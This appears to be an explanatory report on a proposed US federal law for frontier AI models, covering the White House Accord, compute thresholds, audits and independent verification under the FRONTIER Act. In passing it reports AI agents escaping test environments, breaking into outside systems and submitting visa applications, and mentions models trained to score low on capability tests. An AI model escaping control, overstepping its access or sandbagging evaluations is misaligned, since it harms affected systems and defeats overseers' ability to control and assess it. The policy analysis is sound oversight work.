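# A federal law on frontier AI models: what it would need to contain and whether Congress could pass it over a veto

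## What a federal law on frontier AI would change

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A single model can write software, answer questions in biology or law and, when a user connects it to a computer, carry out long tasks as an "agent" without a person approving each step. Few companies can afford to train one. The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns. Bills in Congress usually define a frontier model as one whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a threshold such as 10^26.

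No federal statute deals comprehensively with frontier AI models. Pressure for one grew during 2026, after models entered computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and gained access to a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). By September, OpenAI itself was calling for mandatory national legislation (TechTarget, *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it*, 2026). But President Trump opposes new restrictions on AI companies, and the Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

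### Statutes, executive orders and voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment binds only the companies that sign it, lasts only as long as they choose to keep it, and usually carries no penalty. An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies. It can place duties on private companies only where Congress has already granted that power, and any later President can cancel it. A statute binds every company that fits its definitions, whether or not they agree to it. It stays in force until Congress repeals it or it reaches an expiry date set in its text, and Congress can back it with fines, court orders or criminal liability.

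Executive orders on AI have already proved short-lived. President Biden's order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, according to an AFP report in Aletihad (2026). The White House presents the repeal as an achievement, and its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits Trump with eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The AFP report contrasted the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, a statute that requires developers of the most powerful models to test for safety and report incidents.

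The fact sheet accompanied Trump's own June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which is the closest the federal government has come to a testing policy for frontier models. The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also provides for classified benchmarks of what models can do. But participation is voluntary, and officials gain no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

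The *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also sets out ideas for legislation, but Congress has not enacted them, so the main federal instrument on frontier safety is a pledge.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord concerns present-day AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for the whole technology. In an order he signed the same day, he told agencies to use it.

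*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon is not among them, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch that day.

The text fills a single page, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under its terms, set up four layers of control:

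- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during both training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
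- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for following up. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force would commission a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers, and that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary,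 would build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and hacks. According to the White House, the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

The task force and the companies first agreed on deadlines for the Accord on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on boards is looser, since each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The parties set no date by which the auditors must finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*),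 so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had completed an assessment.

A signatory that breaks the Accord faces no legal consequences. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In October, the leaders of the task force warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but they specified no penalty. A signatory would risk the President's displeasure and bad publicity, which may matter a good deal to companies that want government contracts and are seeking investors.

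Other laws still apply to harm that a model causes. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, based partly on a state computer-fraud law. But such a suit comes after the damage, and its outcome does not depend on whether the company had hired an auditor by December 31.

The signatories and some of the President's advisers disagree about what the Accord is for. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The text is compatible with the first reading, since the signatories, including Trump, accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations. Six companies have also agreed to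 internal controls, outside audit and board review, which will make it harder for them to argue that a statute requiring those things is unworkable.

### President Trump's position

Trump has consistently opposed new AI rules in his public statements since the summer's incidents. On social media in September, he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the technology needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added that the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported these posts alongside his standing opposition to any restrictions from Congress. When reporters asked him two weeks later why the public should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're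 outstanding people." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance also spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

He opposes restrictions on developers, but he does not oppose every AI law. He has asked Congress to write the term "super intelligence" into statute, and his administration has favored preemption, in which federal law displaces state AI laws. A bill that combined safety duties with preemption would therefore offer him something he wants.

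Reporting on the president's position through early December 2026 contains no White House threat to veto a specific AI bill. The closest is his remark before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, which was about Democratic legislation in general. The lack of a threat is weak evidence of what he would do, because the White House normally issues formal veto threats when a bill is close to a floor vote, and by mid-September none of the bipartisan AI safety bills had enough support to get a vote.

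### The bills before Congress

Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The table lists the main ones that bear on frontier models (Roll Call and Giella, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

| Bill | Sponsors | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.), Rep. Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) | Large developers publish their protocols for catastrophic risk; preempts state laws on AI development for three years |
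| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sen. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.), Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | Energy Department program to test advanced AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.), Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | Developers maintain a means of shutdown; federal officials can order its use |
| Thune–Klobuchar draft | Sen. John Thune (R-S.D.), Sen. Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.), working with Sen. Ted Cruz (R-Texas) | Catastrophic risk; text unreleased as of September 2026 |
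| AI Emergency Button Act | Sen. John Kennedy (R-La.) | Developers install a means for humans to shut a system down |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Rep. Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.), Rep. Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.) | National standards for identifying, monitoring and revoking AI agents |
| AI Safety Board bill | Sen. Mark Warner (D-Va.), Sen. Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) | New board in the Commerce Department sets enforceable standards |

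Two of these bills reached the Senate floor in September and went no further. The Senate blocked Kennedy's bill. Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his own, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected. All bills that have not become law die when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it must start over with a new number and new committee hearings.

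### Competing views of what a statute should do

House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks Congress should leave safety to the companies. He said in September that they can slow down if they wish, and that a government moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. He also argued that technical progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete. Anyone drafting a statute faces the same difficulty, because the models change within months and laws are seldom updated that quickly.

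The problem with self-policing is the companies' incentives. Schatz asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for some of the largest stock offerings in history would put safety ahead of shareholder profit. On the day of the Accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican who rejects the word "hoax", wants the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to codify some of them afterwards, with consequences for companies that break them.

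Other members want developers to disclose what they do and submit to outside checks. The Obernolte–Trahan bill relies mainly on disclosure. Trahan has said it would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, rather than inside the national security agencies. Much of the argument in the Senate is about who should check developers and how much power the checkers should have. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wants independent testing and opposes preempting state law if the federal standard is weak. Cruz accepts that the warnings deserve attention but thinks Warner's bill would give too much authority to the proposed board and the Commerce Department. He would prefer a role for "independent judges".

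Advocates of binding limits reply that disclosure can reveal a danger without removing it. Hawley wants mandatory testing before deployment. Amodei has been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and a campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to do so. An American statute alone would slow only the developers within its reach, which is Johnson's main objection. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center blames the race between developers and argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in that race will reduce the risk. People who favor regulation also disagree about limits. Bill Gates dismissed the debate over kill switches as premature and urged mandatory monitoring instead.

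In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving fast, but think the effects will depend more on how quickly people and institutions adapt. They consider resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand misuse and failure, the most neglected defense. A law based on this view would direct money and duties to the agencies, utilities and hospitals that have to absorb an attack, as well as to developers. Of the bills in the table, the Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest, because its standards would help organizations find and shut out agents in their own networks. Resilience measures do not compete with audits or limits for legal authority, so Congress could adopt them alongside either. They would do less about a model that its own developer could not control.

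### Four tests for a provision

Whichever purpose Congress chooses, a provision is more likely to change what developers do if it binds companies that would prefer not to comply and if someone other than the developer checks compliance. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays is less free to report bad news than a government tester. The consequences of a breach also need to be large enough to weigh against the profit from an early release.

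The last question is whether the provision covers models that a company uses only internally. Many proposals impose duties when a company releases a model, but several of the incidents of 2026 involved models that were still being tested. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed began in evaluation environments, and the first case before the Super Intelligence Force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

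The June executive order does poorly on these tests. It offers an outside check only if the developer agrees, it carries no penalty, and its 30-day period is counted back from a release, so a model that stays inside the company is never reviewed. The Accord does better on internal use, because its controls apply during training as well as deployment, but it is not legally binding and the companies hire their own auditors. Congress could enact the Accord's four layers almost unchanged. To pass all four tests, the law would also need a penalty and an auditor who answers to someone besides the company.

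## Which models and companies the law would cover

As Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, uses training compute to determine which models it covers and company size to determine how much their developers must do. These are the two measurements that American drafters use most. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

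### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The bill defines a "foundation model" as a general-purpose model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The July text misprints this figure as "10✖26", which equals 260. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended number, and Congress would have to correct the error before passing the bill.

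The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification the developer applies afterwards. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well.

A common approximation puts the original run at six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training data. About two of the six operations go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation takes the active ones. For a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens:

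- original run: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations;
- after a further 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning: 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

The bill would cover the model only once the reinforcement learning is added to the original run. A developer that stopped the reinforcement learning at 0.9 × 10^25 operations would have used 9.9 × 10^25 in total and would have no obligations under the bill for that model.

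A developer near the threshold could also dispute how its training computing is counted. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many attempts, and the bill does not specify whether the computing used to generate them counts as training. The definition also does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability while its own training computing stays low. The drafters knew about distillation, because an emergency order under the bill would extend to later models trained largely on the outputs of the model it names.

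### Capable models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's models on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. A colleague of Kaplan's confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Most of that year's Claude models would therefore not be frontier models under the July text.

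Anthropic has not published which of its models are above the line. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that several versions of Claude Opus are below it and that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above it. He revised his estimate for the Opus 4 series from 3 × 10^26 operations to about 7 × 10^25, which is close to the example above, assuming about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter. If a well-informed outsider can be wrong by a factor of about four, a regulator could not rely on public estimates to catch a developer that misstated its count.

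One model above the threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the bill's main duties would apply only to its frontier models. A developer must publish a report before releasing a frontier model, must report incidents involving one, and can receive an emergency order about one. A frontier developer could therefore release a highly capable model below the threshold without meeting these requirements and still comply with the law.

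The gap will probably widen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Most of the bill's duties on large developers would not begin until a year after enactment.

Nesov was less worried than some others in the discussion, because what matters is how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for the first Fable 5 model and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. The threshold may well keep covering each year's largest training runs, but it is much less likely to cover the companies that reproduce those results a year or two later.

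### A threshold that can only rise

Over time, a fixed computing threshold will also cover some models that are nowhere near the frontier, because better chips, cheaper computing and growing investment will let more developers cross it. The law firm Orrick described this as "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), its guide to the state law that uses the same 10^26 figure.

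Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, which would keep the law from covering more models and companies than intended as those figures grow. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether to raise them. No provision allows the Under Secretary to lower them to cover capable models that more efficient training has brought below the compute threshold.

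This fits poorly with the bill's own criterion. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the others, allowing for advances in algorithms and hardware. After a year of rapid algorithmic progress, meeting that criterion could require a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary would have no power to set. Congress would have to pass another statute to lower it.

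### Size tiers

Every frontier developer, however small, would have to report on new models and critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer is one that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also have to publish a frontier AI framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would also have to retain an independent verification organization. Affiliates' revenue and spending count toward the totals, which are recalculated on the first day of each month.

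Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, said that linking coverage to AI investment would let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The tiers do achieve that, but they also produce some odd results, because a company leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion of its investors' money and has nothing to sell does not have to produce a framework or undergo an audit, even if its model is the most capable in the world.

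Two details in the bill's definitions could affect which companies it covers. The list of AI development spending includes training, modification, security and evaluation, but not the cost of running models for customers. A company that uses the same data centers for both could attribute more of their cost to serving customers, and so report less development spending. The bill also defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", where commercial statutes usually use the phrase "directly or indirectly". Under a literal reading, a parent that owns a laboratory outright might not count as its affiliate. This is probably a drafting error, but it matters because some frontier developers belong to much larger groups.

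### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a covered developer must assess and reduce. The bill requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

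- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes information that people can find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The bill counts intangible property but not a fall in share value.

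The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents. A thousand AI-assisted frauds of $2 million each would cost the victims $2 billion without meeting the definition. Political manipulation, discrimination and mass surveillance also fall outside the definition unless they lead to deaths or property losses on the required scale. The exclusion for lawful federal activity removes most military and intelligence use.

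The weapons clause raises a harder problem because it applies only to help that is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) had already made the same help public. The exclusion for published information rules out that argument when the source is another foundation model, but it covers only information, not other assistance such as an agent that writes and tests attack code. Congress could settle the point by adding the exclusion's wording on foundation models to the weapons clause.

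### Open-weight, foreign and internal-only models

The bill has no exemption for open-weight models. Publishing a model's parameters counts as deploying it, and the bill lists publishing an existing model's parameters as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new report. It is unclear whether the bill covers those who modify the model afterwards. The bill counts computing used in both the original run and later fine-tuning of "a preceding foundation model", so a start-up that made small changes to a very large open-weight model could arguably become a frontier developer itself. If only the start-up's own computing counts, the bill would cover almost nobody who modifies an open-weight model, even to remove its safeguards.

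Foreign developers are covered if they operate "in interstate or foreign commerce", which includes a Chinese company selling access to American customers. The government can fine a company with assets or customers in the United States, but it has little power over a laboratory that posts its model on the internet and does no business in the country. It would also have to rely on the laboratory's own account of how much computing it used.

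The July text is fairly strong on internal-only models. Its definition of a foundation model includes one that is merely "used" in commerce, and large developers must send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The outside assessments required of very large developers must also cover internal use. The public would learn less, because the report on a new model is due only when the developer makes the model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count.

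Unreleased models are an important category. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts included three of them, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last was well ahead of the best Claude model on sale. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an earlier internal model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

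Coverage during a developer's first large training run is less certain. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a new entrant could argue that it has no frontier model until its training run passes that threshold. California's law avoids this problem by also covering anyone who "intends to use" that much computing, as quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

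### Other ways to draw the line

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised the state's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue as clear and narrow, but acknowledged that the definition could be improved.

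Congress could instead set a spending threshold and apply the law to every general-purpose model developed by a company above it. This would cover all of the Claude models, however efficiently Anthropic trained them. Companies would know whether the law applied to them, and auditors could check their accounts. But the law would also cover many harmless models, and because efficiency gains reduce the money needed as well as the computing, it would miss a small company that produced a dangerous model cheaply.

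Measured capability is closest to what legislators are worried about, but it is the hardest to write into law. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the law covered that model. Anthropic's version of the index uses some internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A developer also learns a model's score only after training it.

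OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a measure. It tracks how well a model predicts text after its original training run. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluator METR who considered it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. But perplexity does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical results on this kind of measure but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better on it than o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. Kaplan warned that a limit on this measure alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model's capabilities with tests of whether it can escape monitoring and of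 how much AI contributes to building its successors.

Congress could also keep the compute threshold and let an agency raise or lower it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained 2026*. Lowering the threshold to that level would cover the model in the worked example, which used nine times that much compute. It would bring in more developers, but the size tiers would spare small ones the expensive duties.

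| Boundary | How a developer could avoid it | Open-weight models | Foreign models | Internal-only models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Stop training just short of it, or distill a larger model | Covers large original runs; unclear for later changes | Officials depend on the developer's figures | Covers them, but outsiders cannot see the count |
| Company spending | Split the company, or book training as customer service | Misses small groups that modify a rich company's model | Officials need foreign accounts | Covers them without waiting for a release |
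| Measured capability | Test without the best tools, or train the model to score low | Anyone can test them, including modified versions | Officials can test those they can obtain | Officials need access inside the company |
| Adjustable compute threshold | Lobby the agency, or release before a change takes effect | A lower line reaches efficient models, but not copies already in circulation | Officials depend on the developer's figures | The agency must know about them to choose a sensible level |

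Spending is probably the best main test for the largest companies, because it is the only one of the four that automatically covers both their efficient models and their unreleased ones. The law could then use a compute threshold for other companies and let officials designate a model below it if tests reveal dangerous capabilities. If the threshold is adjustable, officials who dislike the law could raise it until it covers hardly anyone. The July text already lets them try, subject to its criterion and court review. Congress could limit this risk by writing a maximum threshold into the statute.

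## Required testing and outside assessment

A law can require a developer to write safety rules and follow them, to let an outsider check that it followed them, or to meet a standard that someone else set. Suppose a developer's rules say it will ask each new model 100 questions about making biological weapons and treat the model as safe if it answers fewer than 60 correctly. If the developer publishes its rules, outsiders can see that threshold, and an auditor can confirm that staff asked the questions and acted on the score. But neither publication nor an audit establishes whether 60 is too high or whether the questions are good. A developer can also make its audit easier to pass by promising less.

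The FRONTIER Act contains all three duties, but only very large developers would have to meet an outside standard.

### The framework and the compliance audit

Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer has a year from enactment to publish a frontier AI framework. It must explain how the developer:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checks each model against them;
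- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
- brings in third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- protects its models' parameters from theft and tampering;
- identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them;
- makes sure that its own staff carry out the framework.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The requirements must cover each item on the list, but the bill does not specify how strict they should be.

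The developer must follow its framework as well as publish it, so breaking its own rules would also break federal law. However, it can change those rules without anyone's approval, and it has 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. A developer whose new model exceeded a risk threshold could therefore raise the threshold, release the model and explain the change a month later, as long as the framework still met the federal minimum.

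The annual audit covers only compliance with the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor has access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, although the developer may require it to read documents on site without taking notes or copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the framework and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

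The bill is inconsistent about how much of the audit the government would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress should resolve this before passing the bill, because a regulator that sees only the redacted report cannot check the redactions.

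### How independent verification would work

An independent verification organization (IVO) would assess whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The process has five steps:

1. An applicant sends the Under Secretary a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and check them, how it will keep up with the technology, and the qualifications of its staff.
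2. The Under Secretary grants a license after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
3. The developer retains a licensed IVO and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request.
4. The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot get it softened first.
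5. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections. The IVO has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer passes this opinion to the Under Secretary.

If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must file another report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

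None of this would start quickly. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, and developers have up to a year from the first suitable license to retain an IVO. Even if the Under Secretary issued that license the day the rules came out, the first report might not arrive until two years after enactment. The bill sets no deadline for the first license, so an Under Secretary who never found an adequate applicant would postpone the duty indefinitely. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the bill establishes this official in a single line of its definitions, even though much of the law depends on the role.

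A bad assessment does not block a release. The developer must describe its response, but the text does not generally require it to make the corrections. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so the Under Secretary could create such a duty by rule. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order.

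The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license after finding that its plan was misleading, that it departed from the plan in a way that damaged its work, that it lost its independence, that its methods became obsolete, or that it broke its other duties. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out to fall short of the standard, unless the IVO shows that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer was to blame for not making it.

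This exception rewards an IVO for putting unfavorable findings in writing, but the threat of revocation works only if someone discovers the failure. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might keep its client for years before anyone noticed. In the meantime, the bill would protect it from almost all lawsuits over harm from the models it assessed.

### The standard of "acceptable levels"

IVOs apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, the model passes when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*.

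Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. If each life is valued at $13 million, close to the Department of Transportation's figure, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 × $13 million, or $1.3 billion. The model passes easily, and would still pass until the probability of the attack reached about 38%.

Now suppose another safeguard would cost $100 million and halve the original risk, preventing $650 million in expected losses. The standard still would not require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

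The bill does not say who should estimate the benefits. The developer has the most information and the strongest reason to exaggerate. A developer could also argue that staying ahead of China is a benefit, which would be almost impossible to measure and could outweigh nearly anything. The standard also does not account for who gains and who loses, even though the people killed in an attack might never have used the model.

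A law could reasonably weigh a model's benefits against its risks. A standard that tolerated no risk would ban every frontier model, including those that help find new medicines or repair insecure software. Federal agencies already compare costs and benefits routinely, and a general standard can still work after changes in technology that would make a detailed rule useless.

Congress could keep the comparison and also require developers to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, a rule borrowed from negligence law. In the example, the developer would have to adopt the $100 million safeguard. A fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe would be stricter, but nobody can currently measure such small probabilities with any confidence, and it is easier to judge whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost.

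### Who chooses the assessor

The July text lets each very large developer choose and pay its own IVO. Only a handful of companies are likely to reach that tier, so an IVO might lose a large part of its income if one client left. The ban on fees that depend on the findings applies to compliance auditors, but the section on IVOs has no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest mostly to regulation. The auditors companies are hiring under the White House Accord have the same conflict.

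On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would guarantee evaluators' access, have the government assign evaluators to developers, and require evaluators to recommend corrections.

The July text already gives IVOs access to whatever is "reasonably necessary", but it also lets developers impose "reasonable" security restrictions. A developer could dispute the meaning of those words until after a launch, and the IVO would have to describe the limits on its access in its report. A guarantee of access would help most if it listed what evaluators need, such as versions of a model without its safeguards, records of its reasoning, and enough time before release.

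The duty to recommend corrections is a smaller change. Under the July text, an IVO's report must list any corrections it recommends, so an IVO that wanted to please its client could identify a weakness and play down what to do about it. An explicit duty would make that harder, but it would not oblige the developer to act.

Government assignment matters most, because a developer that chooses its own assessor can reward a lenient one. The best evidence comes from a two-year pollution-control experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). Some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some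 of their readings checked. Auditors chosen by the plants routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of assignment. Inspectors also cannot repeat a judgment about catastrophic risk the way they can repeat a pollution reading. Still, the experiment suggests that Trahan should combine assignment with fixed fees and spot checks. The July text provides a basis for the checks because it lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to validate earlier findings.

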